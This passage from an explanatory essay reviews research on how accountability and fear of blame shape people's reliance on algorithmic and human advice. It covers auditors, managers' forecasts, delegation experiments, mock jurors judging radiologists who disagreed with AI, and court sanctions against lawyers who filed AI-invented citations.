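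The timing of accountability matters because people can only think more carefully about a decision they haven't made yet. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgment were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Telling people after they had seen the evidence didn't help. People who have already committed themselves tend to spend their effort defending what they did. One study found that accountability made people stick more firmly to a failing course of action, though Sluga notes that a later attempt to replicate the effect failed.

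Early accountability to a neutral audience does not always help, either. Hoffmann and colleagues' participants became no more accurate when they had to explain their estimates. Researchers are still working out when it helps people use algorithmic advice. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes an earlier experiment of theirs in which Dutch participants tended to adopt an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. They designed a second experiment to test whether people do this less if they know beforehand that they will be accountable.

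Lerner and Tetlock's distinction between audiences with known and unknown views matters for machine advice because a recommendation from the employer's own software can look like the employer's opinion. Without that recommendation, a doctor who didn't know the hospital's views might have prepared to justify a decision by examining the patient carefully. With it, the doctor has a good idea of which answer will satisfy the hospital, so the same duty to justify the decision could lead the doctor to conform.

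### Accountability and automation bias

Older evidence on automated aids suggests that accountability makes people check advice more. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer commission errors, in which a person accepts a recommendation despite evidence against it. Lerner and Tetlock's model would predict this, because people can't conform to an audience's preferred answer when the audience wants only accuracy. The finding concerns automation from a quarter of a century ago, but it still informs the discussion of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that appear to affect how large and persistent automation bias is.

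Comparisons between studies fit this only loosely. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found experts who resisted automation bias in their own work, but also two studies in which people with expert training showed it on tasks outside their jobs. In one, they labelled medical articles by topic. General expertise was evidently not enough to protect them. They may have been careless because nothing depended on the labels, or lacked practice at labelling.

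### Auditors and reported numbers

Auditors' work is itself reviewed, so accounting researchers have long been interested in how the need to justify decisions affects auditors (e.g. Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher, 1997). *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) describes research in which auditors react to accountability in both ways predicted by Lerner and Tetlock's model. Auditors who expect a review by someone whose views they don't know justify their conclusions more thoroughly. But in a study by Wilks (2002), subordinates who knew their supervisor's view of a company's chances of survival tended to provide evidence that agreed with it.

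Aghazadeh and colleagues then tested whether accountability changes how people use algorithms. They asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs and the prices of similar houses. Half were deciding whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. The others were making a reporting decision: they had to state the value on a business loan application that a loan officer would examine. After their first estimate, participants saw a valuation from either a human estate agent or an online algorithm, always 6% below their own. Some also read that 90% of the advisor's valuations were accurate.

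Without that accuracy rate, people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when filling in the loan application. The estate agent's weight barely changed, from about 0.57 for the sale (worked out from the published averages) to 0.58 for the loan application. So the loan application made people rely more on the algorithm in particular. If it had only made them cautious and willing to accept any lower figure, the agent's weight would have risen too.

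Participants don't seem to have preferred the algorithm because they thought more highly of it. They generally rated the estate agent as slightly more credible (5.3 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). Aghazadeh and colleagues think people turn to algorithms when they want to appear objective. In a supplementary experiment, participants told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm more strongly than those told to aim for accuracy. This is some of the better evidence that people use a machine's number because it is easy to defend.

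Giving people the accuracy rate had the opposite pattern of effects. For the loan application, it raised the weight on the estate agent from 0.58 to 0.79 but left the algorithm's weight about the same (0.72 without the rate and 0.70 with it). For the sale, it raised the algorithm's weight from 0.53 to 0.65. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that accountable people examine an advisor more critically, and so notice that an algorithm with 90% accuracy is wrong 10% of the time. If they are right, accountability made people both rely on the algorithm and scrutinise it.

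Several features of the study call for caution. The house was imaginary, and no loan officer read the application. People's concern about justifying their use of the advice differed only slightly between the two tasks (3.8 against 3.4 out of seven). The researchers had not specifically predicted the increase from 0.53 to 0.72. Their credibility score also averages what participants thought of the advice with what they expected others to think of it, so it cannot separate belief in the advice from what could be a search for protection.

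Other accounting research also limits how far the result extends. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that people in reporting settings generally discount an algorithm's advice relative to a human's, especially when they face a high risk of inspection. Following an algorithm probably protects people from blame only if the inspector is likely to respect the algorithm.

### Checking advice or sheltering behind it

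People who are accountable for a decision have a reason to check the advice they get, because they don't want to answer for a mistake they could have caught. They also have a reason to follow it, so that any mistake won't be theirs alone. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on how much blame people get for following bad advice compared with overriding good advice.

In a hypothetical example, a wrong decision does 10 units of harm, which the decision-maker cares about. A check finds something suspicious in one case out of ten, and in those cases the advice is wrong 70% of the time. Checking takes 0.6 units of effort per case. Anyone who doesn't check, or finds nothing suspicious, follows the advice.

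| Blame for a mistake after following | Blame for a mistake after overriding | Expected loss from following suspicious advice | Expected loss from overriding it | What a check is worth per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 30 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

With no blame, checking the advice isn't worth the effort. If both kinds of mistake carry the same blame, checking becomes worthwhile, and the person overrides advice that looks wrong. In the last row, the total blame is the same, but all of it falls on people who override. Since people would then follow the advice even if it looked wrong, they have no reason to check it, and more accountability of this kind makes them check less.

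Many workplaces are closer to the last row. In EAGLE, only the doctors who declined the scan had to give a reason, and any rule that requires reasons only from people who reject advice would have the same effect elsewhere. Process accountability can correct the imbalance if everyone has to explain how they reached a decision and "the software recommended it" doesn't count as an explanation.

For the reasons Lerner and Tetlock give, people are more likely to check a recommendation if they expect, before they see it, to answer to someone who wants the right decision and hasn't endorsed the software. A review announced after they have decided mostly gives them a reason to collect arguments for whatever they did.

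People also have to be able to check the advice. Many of Beck and colleagues' participants apparently checked the greenhouse gas figures and still missed the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Making such people more accountable would give them more to fear from a mistake without making them better at finding one. Following the software might then be their safest option.

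## Whether people rely more on an advisor who can take the blame

Nobody can fire or sue software, so people who follow advice to protect themselves from blame might gain less by following a machine than by following a person. Bonaccio and Dalal took this view in a 2006 review of research on advice, writing that motives such as sharing responsibility "become salient only in the case of human advisors". Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) quote this sentence in *Managerial advice-taking* and set out to test it.

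Some philosophical arguments support Bonaccio and Dalal's view. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, list the usual conditions for holding an agent responsible: it must have helped to cause the outcome, chosen freely, and been able to consider the consequences. Some philosophers add that it must be able to suffer from blame. A computer meets only the first condition. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) also reports the argument that AI cannot meet the requirements for moral responsibility.

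A decision-maker can use a machine as a scapegoat even if it isn't guilty, though, as long as blaming it would satisfy their boss or ease their own conscience. In interviews from 1995 that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 21% of computer science students held a computer morally responsible for wrongdoing.

### Managers with a bad sales forecast

Aschauer and colleagues ran an online experiment with managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, who all had a budget and supervised at least one employee. Each manager imagined running a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast its sales for the next year.

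1. The manager sees five years of sales figures, along with the forecasts an advisor made for those years. Some managers read that the advisor is a human marketing expert, and others that it is an AI.
2. The advisor recommends a forecast for the coming year, which the manager can adjust.
3. The manager earns €1.25 plus a tiny share of the unit's profit, which shrinks as the forecast gets worse.
4. If the forecast misses actual sales by more than 10%, the board questions the manager's competence and demands a written justification of at least 200 characters.
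5. Some managers can avoid the writing. If they leave the advisor's forecast unadjusted, they don't have to justify it, however wrong it turns out to be.

The researchers made the forecasts poor on purpose. Each one was 0.7 times the latest sales figure plus 0.3 times the previous forecast. This formula averages past sales, so it is unsuitable for growing sales, and sales here grew by about 5% a year. Every manager saw the same numbers. A manager who wanted to be accurate should have adjusted the recommendation, while one who wanted to avoid the justification should have left it alone.

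| Advisor | Excused from writing if they didn't adjust? | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

The excuse roughly halved managers' adjustments to the human expert's forecast but did not reduce their adjustments to the AI's. Managers considered the two advisors about equally trustworthy and competent. They also treated the two advisors alike when they had no excuse, so a general dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the difference.

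Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers were sharing responsibility with the human expert, and think managers expect their superiors to blame an expert more readily than a machine. Observers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) shifted slightly more responsibility to a human advisor than to an AI, but they didn't punish people any less for following the human.

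The statistical results are less clear than the averages. Aschauer and colleagues conclude from a p-value of 0.008 for the effect of the excuse that managers give more weight to any advisor they can blame. But their regression also includes a term for the combination of excuse and AI, so the 0.008 applies only to the human expert. Across both advisors, the average adjustment fell only from about 5.1% to 4.7%. The difference between the human and the AI, which is the result that matters here, had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

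### Managers who felt comfortable with the AI

Aschauer and colleagues also expected managers to use an AI as a scapegoat more readily if they saw it as socially competent, meaning able to listen, express itself and cope with criticism in conversation. The researchers thought such an advisor could help managers justify a bad forecast to an angry superior.

They measured social competence with four items from a questionnaire about attitudes to robots. Among managers who could use the excuse, those who gave the AI a low score adjusted its forecast by 6.85%, and those who gave it a high score adjusted it by 4.48%. For the human expert, the figures were 2.39% and 3.00%. So social competence seemed to matter only for the AI, although the p-value for this pattern was 0.071.

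This is suggestive at best. Only 33 managers had both the AI and the excuse, so splitting them in two left about 16 in each half. The questions were about how comfortable a manager felt dealing with such an advisor, not whether the board would accept the advisor as an excuse. The managers also answered after making their forecast, so their answers may have reflected what they had just done.

### Problems with the managers' excuse

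The excuse protected managers from blame, but it also saved them from writing two or three sentences. Under the study's pay formula, the extra 1.4 percentage points of error with the human expert cost a manager about five cents. Plenty of people would give up five cents to avoid that writing, whether or not they cared about blame.

Aschauer and colleagues reply that managers who only disliked writing would have used the excuse equally with both advisors. This is a fair point, but it also raises a problem for their own explanation, because managers who wanted to avoid justifying themselves could do so just as well by following the AI's advice. One possible explanation is that managers still worried about what the board would think of them, since the excuse covered only the writing. Another is that some were reluctant to overrule a human expert out of courtesy, and the excuse gave them a reason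 not to.

Managers who could use the excuse also reported feeling less responsible for the forecast, whether the advisor was an AI or a human. So the AI seems to have worked as a scapegoat in their own minds, even though they didn't follow its advice more closely. This is evidence against the claim that people can share responsibility only with human advisors, but it also shows that feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily change what people do.

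The sample raises a more serious concern. The researchers started with 225 managers and excluded everyone who got a comprehension question wrong, which left 87 with no excuse available and 56 with one. If the original groups were about the same size, the screening removed roughly a quarter of the managers without the excuse and half of those with it. The remaining managers in the two conditions might then have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read instructions. The most important group also had only 23 managers, so a few unusual people could have moved its average a lot.

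### Choosing between a human and an algorithm

A larger study supports the idea that people look for an advisor who can share the responsibility. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), Gazit, Arazy and Hertz asked 806 people to imagine making a medical or financial decision. They rated how responsible a human advisor and an algorithmic one would be, then chose between them. Some also read a disclaimer that the advisor took no responsibility for the outcome.

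Participants saw the human advisors as more responsible than the algorithms, and this perception affected how often they preferred the human. The disclaimer changed how responsible the human advisors seemed but not how responsible the algorithms seemed, presumably because people hadn't expected an algorithm to take much responsibility. The analysis controlled for how competent the advisors seemed, so people apparently preferred humans not only because they thought humans gave better advice.

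The researchers controlled the disclaimer but not the perceptions that predicted people's choices. Someone who already preferred human advisors might have rated them as more responsible for that reason. Answering questions about responsibility just before choosing could also have made people think about it more than they normally would. The decisions were imagined, so nothing was at stake. A real risk of losing money or harming patients might make people more eager to share responsibility, or might make them care more about who gives the better advice.

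The study is also about whom people consult, which comes before deciding whether to follow the advice. A doctor who would rather ask a colleague may still follow the software's recommendation when no colleague is available.

### Regret after asking an AI

People might also avoid machine advice because they expect to feel worse if it fails. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. In the story, the new employee notices that colleagues usually ask a senior analyst for help, or that they usually ask an AI tool. The employee then asks one of the two, and the client is unhappy with the analysis. Participants rated how much regret they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5.

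| Whom the employee asked | Regret if others usually ask the analyst | Regret if others usually ask the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Senior analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

(These figures combine the published averages for stories about colleagues and stories about a superior, which differed little.)

Asking the AI increased regret by 0.89 points overall. The effect was smaller where AI use was normal, but it didn't disappear. Kornowicz and colleagues found that participants' own explanations put less blame on technology than on humans. Participants whose employee had asked the analyst even though everyone else used AI often blamed the analyst. But when explaining how they would justify themselves to their manager, some participants said they had overestimated the AI, so it did provide a kind of excuse.

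Regret here is hard to separate from belief in the advice. One participant wrote that the analyst might have given "better and more personalised guidance". People who think they passed up better advice have good reason to regret it, even if they don't care who gets the blame.

If people expected a deviation penalty for avoiding the AI, employees who asked the analyst should have regretted it more when everyone else used AI. The bottom row of the table shows that their regret was almost the same (3.3 against 3.2). This suggests that working among people who use AI doesn't by itself make it risky to ask a human instead. The result doesn't show what happens to someone who overrules a recommendation the AI has already given, because none of the imaginary employees did that.

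### Sharing a selfish decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel gave 399 people, mostly students, a decision with real money. One player could split the money equally, with 5 units (€10) each, or take 6 units and leave another person with 1. Some players decided alone. Others decided with a human partner or a computer, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose the selfish split as often as players in earlier human pairs had.

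Players who shared the decision with a human rated their responsibility for the outcome about 14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than players who decided alone. Players who shared it with a computer rated theirs another 2 points lower, but that difference could easily be chance. Guilt hardly differed between the groups. Selfish choices were most common among players with a human partner and least common among those who decided alone, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

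On this evidence, a computer reduces a person's sense of responsibility about as much as a human does. The experiment had roughly 60 active players in each condition, so it could have missed a modest difference. Given the confidence interval, though, any extra reduction from a human partner is unlikely to have exceeded about 4 points.

However, players with a partner may have rated themselves less responsible because they had less control, rather than as an excuse. Players who decided alone could bring about the selfish split themselves, while those with a partner needed the partner to choose it too. A fair-minded observer might also have called them less responsible. A decision-maker doesn't need an advisor's consent, so sharing a decision with a machine could make people feel less responsible even if taking advice from one did not.

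### Handing the decision over

Studies disagree about whether people prefer to delegate decisions to a human or a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants could delegate a decision that affected someone else. About 27% delegated it to an algorithm and 73% to a person, even though the algorithm exactly copied how people had behaved in an earlier game.

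Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the opposite in two experiments with 5,639 participants, who delegated a choice between two donations significantly more often to an AI than to another participant. Each participant could send $5 to a charity that gives one child a mosquito net, switch to a $7 donation that provides seven children with vitamin A, or leave the choice to a delegate, which was an AI for some and another participant for others. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Those who delegated never learned which charity received the money, so they couldn't have been hoping to blame the delegate for a result they disliked.

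The human delegate was a poor scapegoat, though. If people delegated to another participant, the researchers applied a choice that this stranger had made, so the stranger took on no extra burden. Nobody could have held either the stranger or the AI to account. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can relieve people of an uncomfortable choice, but not whether they would prefer the machine to a colleague who agreed to take responsibility.

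Hüholt and Szech also asked people how good AI is at making moral decisions. Participants rated it higher when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. A real donation doesn't make an AI better at ethics, so they seem to have adjusted their opinion to suit their wish to delegate. This makes belief and self-protection harder to separate, because someone who wants to avoid responsibility may come to believe sincerely that the machine is good, and would say so if a researcher asked. In the earlier example of the three doctors, a large *b* (fear of blame) can raise *e* (the strength a doctor sees in the evidence).

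People also preferred the machine for investment decisions. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019) had 550 people from the general Swedish population make 25 investment choices. Participants could then replace their choices with those of an algorithm or a finance professional. They were most likely to delegate to the algorithm, less likely to delegate to a professional whose pay depended on the client's result, and least likely to delegate to one on a fixed fee. People with a stronger tendency to shift blame delegated more, and so did people who trusted the agent. If people had mainly wanted somebody to blame, they should not have chosen the algorithm most often. The order makes more sense if they also wanted an agent who would invest well and had no reason to neglect them.

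### Software for people who must explain themselves

*The Buck Stops There* (Stout, Dennis and Wells, 2014) studied people's willingness to delegate a task to software when they expect to have to justify the decisions involved. The researchers told 94 graduate business students about TARA, a program that would arrange their travel to job interviews. Companies would reimburse the costs, and the students might have to explain their arrangements to the university or the companies. Students who felt more accountable were more willing to delegate the task to TARA (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to keep it for themselves.

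Stout and colleagues suggest that the students saw the software as a scapegoat that could be blamed "readily and without complaint". They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and other features of the study suggest different ones. TARA would also record expenses in an account linked to the university and employers, which would help anyone who expected questions about their spending. The students preferred a version of TARA that needed their approval before booking, although approving a booking makes it harder to blame the software. Trust explained about a third of the variation in their willingness to delegate, and felt accountability explained about 8%.

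The study had no human travel agent for comparison, so it can't show that accountability increases reliance on machines more than on people. Aghazadeh and colleagues' experiment on house valuations provides better evidence. Participants who expected a loan officer's scrutiny gave more weight to the algorithm but not to the estate agent.

### Whether fear of blame favours humans or machines

The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate cover from the deviation penalty. Cover depends on how far the decision-maker can pass responsibility to the advisor. A human advisor offers more of it than a machine, at least if the human has some standing and can answer for the advice. The marketing expert and the senior analyst met these conditions, but the stranger in the donation experiment did not. The deviation penalty can be just as large for ignoring a machine as for ignoring a human.

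The earlier example of a doctor deciding whether to test a patient shows how this could work. A needless test still counts as a loss of 1 and a missed illness as a loss of 4, but the advisors now differ in the cover and deviation penalty that come with their advice. The figures are invented.

| Who recommends the test | Cover | Deviation penalty | The doctor tests if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
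| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| A senior colleague | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5/7.5 = 6.7% |
| Software | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9/7.9 = 11.4% |
| Software whose warnings the hospital records | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9/14.9 = 6.0% |

If the penalty for ignoring either advisor is the same, the doctor follows the colleague more readily than the software. But if the hospital records every ignored warning, the software can have more influence than the colleague, even though it offers hardly any protection from blame.

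Responsibility shifting therefore predicts that people will use machine advice less than human advice when they can choose their advisor and want somebody to share the blame, as in the study by Gazit and colleagues. It predicts at least as much use of machine advice when an employer has installed the software, expects staff to follow it and can see when they don't. Most of the experiments that compare humans with machines are about people looking for someone to share the blame, and none measured how much blame people expected for overruling each kind of advisor. Bonaccio and Dalal were probably right that a human makes a better scapegoat, but too quick to conclude that people have no wish to shift responsibility when the advisor is a machine.

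## Whether following a machine's advice reduces blame

A doctor who orders a scan to avoid blame is right to expect protection only if other people blame doctors less for following the software or more for overruling it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same bad act or outcome, changing only the advice that came before it, and comparing the blame with a case in which there was no advice.

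### Paying to punish a selfish choice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra measured both with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*. First, 60 people chose between two ways of dividing points with a carbon-offset charity. The selfish option gave the decision-maker 100 points (£4) and the charity nothing, while the generous option gave the decision-maker 60 and the charity 40. Some chose without advice, and others first read advice written by GPT-4 or another participant that recommended one of the options.

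A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each combination of advice and behaviour, evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took 3 from the decision-maker. They knew what the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they didn't see the text.

| Before the selfish choice | Points spent, AI advice | Points spent, human advice | Average |
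|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish, which the person followed | 4.33 | 4.35 | 4.34 |
| Advice to be generous, which the person defied | 6.03 | 6.21 | 6.12 |

Following selfish advice reduced punishment by 1.07 points, a fifth of the usual amount, while defying generous advice raised it by 0.71 points, or 13%. Both effects are statistically significant but small in money terms. On average, people who followed selfish advice lost 13 of their 100 points, and people who defied generous advice lost 18. Even the second group kept more than the 60 points they would have earned by being generous.

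Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference to punishment. For people who followed selfish advice, the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point. Each evaluator judged both AI-advised and human-advised cases, so they could easily have treated them differently.

Evaluators did distinguish between human and AI advisors when asked about responsibility. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the advisor is), they gave an average of 37.8 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice from a human and 35.7 when the advice came from an AI. Leib and colleagues suggest that evaluators may not have wanted to pay to act on such a small difference. The responsibility question also mentioned the advisor, whereas the punishment question asked only about the decision-maker. In Aschauer and colleagues'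 experiment, managers seemed to expect a human expert's advice to protect them from blame more than an AI's would. If Leib and colleagues' evaluators are typical, such managers are right that people assign more responsibility to a human advisor, but wrong if they expect to be punished less for following one.

Evaluators also slightly punished people for ignoring bad advice, spending 2.24 points on those who chose the generous option against a human's advice to be selfish and 1.92 on those who chose it without advice. Some of the penalty for ignoring advice therefore seems to apply whatever the advice was. Most of it doesn't, because following the advice reduced punishment by 1.78 points for selfish choices and only 0.50 for generous ones.

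A selfish choice is different from a mistake, though. Evaluators may have been lenient because they thought the advice had persuaded someone to be greedy. A doctor who misses an illness didn't want the patient to suffer, so people judging the doctor are more likely to ask whether the doctor was careful.

### Mock jurors and a missed diagnosis

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment on a medical mistake in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 1,334 people read about a patient or family suing a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in the version read by 652 of them and a cancer in the version read by the other 682. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the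 patient.

Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had either missed the problem too or found it. Some also read either that 1% of the scans the AI called clear were not clear, or that 50% of its alarms were false.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
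| It missed the problem too; 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The deviation penalty was clear in both cases. The share of jurors siding with the patient rose from 56.3% to 72.9% when the AI had found the brain bleed, and by more than 13 percentage points when it had found the cancer. The brain bleed figures give a blame factor of about 1.3 (72.9 divided by 56.3), compared with the 2.25 invented for Dr Adams in the earlier example, so the penalty would lower a doctor's threshold for ordering a test by less than it did there. But the jurors only considered cases where the patient had already sued, so the experiment couldn't measure whether a warning in the file might also make patients more likely to sue.

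There is much less evidence that a machine's advice protects against blame. When an AI had made the same mistake, the share siding with the patient was only 6 percentage points lower in the brain-bleed case and 2 points lower in the cancer case, and the brain-bleed difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). But with roughly 130 people in each brain-bleed group, the result is consistent with anything from 6 points more blame to 18 points less, so the experiment doesn't rule out protection.

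The AI's error rate affected blame. In the brain bleed case, a radiologist who agreed with an AI whose all-clear results were wrong only 1% of the time was blamed far less often than one who had no AI (34% against 56.3%). When participants knew that half the AI's alarms were false, overruling a correct alarm no longer increased blame. Both effects were weaker in the cancer case.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that once they learn it makes errors, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who makes one. Another possible explanation is that jurors ask whether the radiologist's confidence was reasonable. It looks sensible to agree with a system whose all-clear results are right 99% of the time, or to overrule alarms that are right no more than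 half the time.

Testing a less accurate AI could distinguish these explanations. Suppose jurors learned that the AI was wrong about 20% of the scans it called clear. If jurors are lenient because they are reminded that AI is fallible, this figure should help a radiologist who agreed with the AI at least as much as the 1% figure did. If jurors instead care whether the radiologist had good reason to trust the AI, it should help less. In that second case, doctors would be best protected from blame when they followed the advisors that most deserve belief, so belief and self-protection would usually lead them to the same choice.

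Neither case involved a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for more tests. Such patients rarely have much to sue over, so accepting a false alarm is the safer mistake for the doctor. Baird makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying that the doctor's caution then causes patients anxiety, discomfort and higher costs.

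### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues next asked whether radiologists could reduce the penalty by working differently. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about a 50-year-old who went to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

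Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of these, 106 out of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. The others read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with its result. Of these, 74 out of 140 (53%) sided with the patient, even though the radiologist had missed the bleed twice.

The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the first experiment, which used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State. Comparing separate experiments is risky, and the second had no group without AI, but the extra reading appears to have removed most of the added blame for disagreeing with the AI. Participants seem to have judged how the radiologist reached the decision as well as the result, so being held accountable for the process can protect someone who disagrees with a machine.

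The study doesn't show whether it was the number of readings or their order that mattered. The paper acknowledges that it may be enough for the radiologist to give an interpretation before seeing the AI's. Nobody knows whether a double reading helps when the AI also misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

These judgments all come from individuals who read a short story. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them. But lawyers on both sides negotiate with a possible jury in mind, so jurors' attitudes can also affect settlements.

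### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

A machine might also leave its human partner with more of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 1,801 people imagined a bank employee processing loans with either a second employee or an AI. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale.

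Participants gave the human between 7 and 14 more points of blame when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. In the first experiment, they imagined being that human and so had a reason to blame the machine, yet they gave themselves 48 points when working with an AI and 41 with a colleague. In the second, they judged somebody else, and gave that person about 65 points for falsifying clients' financial information with an AI and 51 with a colleague. The gap was nearly the same for a filing error that only made another team work some overtime.

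Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume that the human had more freedom to act differently. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 points of the 12-point gap between the two kinds of team. Beliefs about how much of a mind the teammate had didn't explain the gap.

The experiments show that participants assigned less responsibility to an AI than to a human colleague, though they still gave the AI between 34 and 52 points. None of the experiments included somebody working alone, so they don't show whether working with an AI leaves people with more or less of the blame than working alone. On the scale they used, every point that participants withheld from the AI also had to go to the human. Kirchkamp and Strobel's players instead rated their own responsibility separately,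 and a computer partner reduced those ratings about as much as a human partner did.

The AI was also a teammate rather than an advisor whose recommendation someone could reject. The researchers hadn't preregistered the experiments, which measured only what people said about an imaginary bank. Leib and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference in stated responsibility, and it had no effect on punishment.

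### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have had many opportunities to decide whether relying on an AI excuses a mistake, because language models sometimes invent court decisions or quotations and some lawyers have filed them without checking. In an early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court ruled in June 2023 on a filing with ten cases invented by ChatGPT. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has collected rulings on such filings from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the software company Vaquill.

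Judges have repeatedly rejected lawyers' excuses for misusing AI. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief that AI had largely written and for not being forthcoming about it. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, interprets the opinion to mean that lawyers cannot plead ignorance of the problem because it has been so widely publicized.

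Using a professional legal product doesn't reduce blame either. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer had drafted briefs with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. The cases in the briefs were real but some of the quotations weren't, and the court treated this as the same offence as citing invented cases, according to Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*. The lawyer had also left the checking to staff. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* reports that the court called this inadequate, replaced the lawyer, refused to pay for the work on the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. Research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading products, so lawyers have less reason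 to trust such tools than the branding suggests.

Penalties can be much heavier. The Sixth Circuit imposed $30,000 in sanctions in another appeal (Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal*, 2026). A New York judge ended a case over invented citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer had also neglected other clients. When asked for the four cases, the lawyer had sent the court 1,395 pages that didn't include them.

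Honesty seems to help more than blaming the software. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Courts also expect more from lawyers than from people who represent themselves. Among the recent decisions that Charlotin listed in May 2026, people representing themselves usually got a warning, while lawyers often had to pay.

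The newest rule assigns the responsibility in advance. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 this federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. If they break the rule, the court can strike the document, dismiss the appeal or make them pay. Somebody who has signed such a statement can hardly blame the AI afterwards. (Henderson also reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases this year. This is hard to square with a total that has tripled since December, unless many of the additions are older decisions.)

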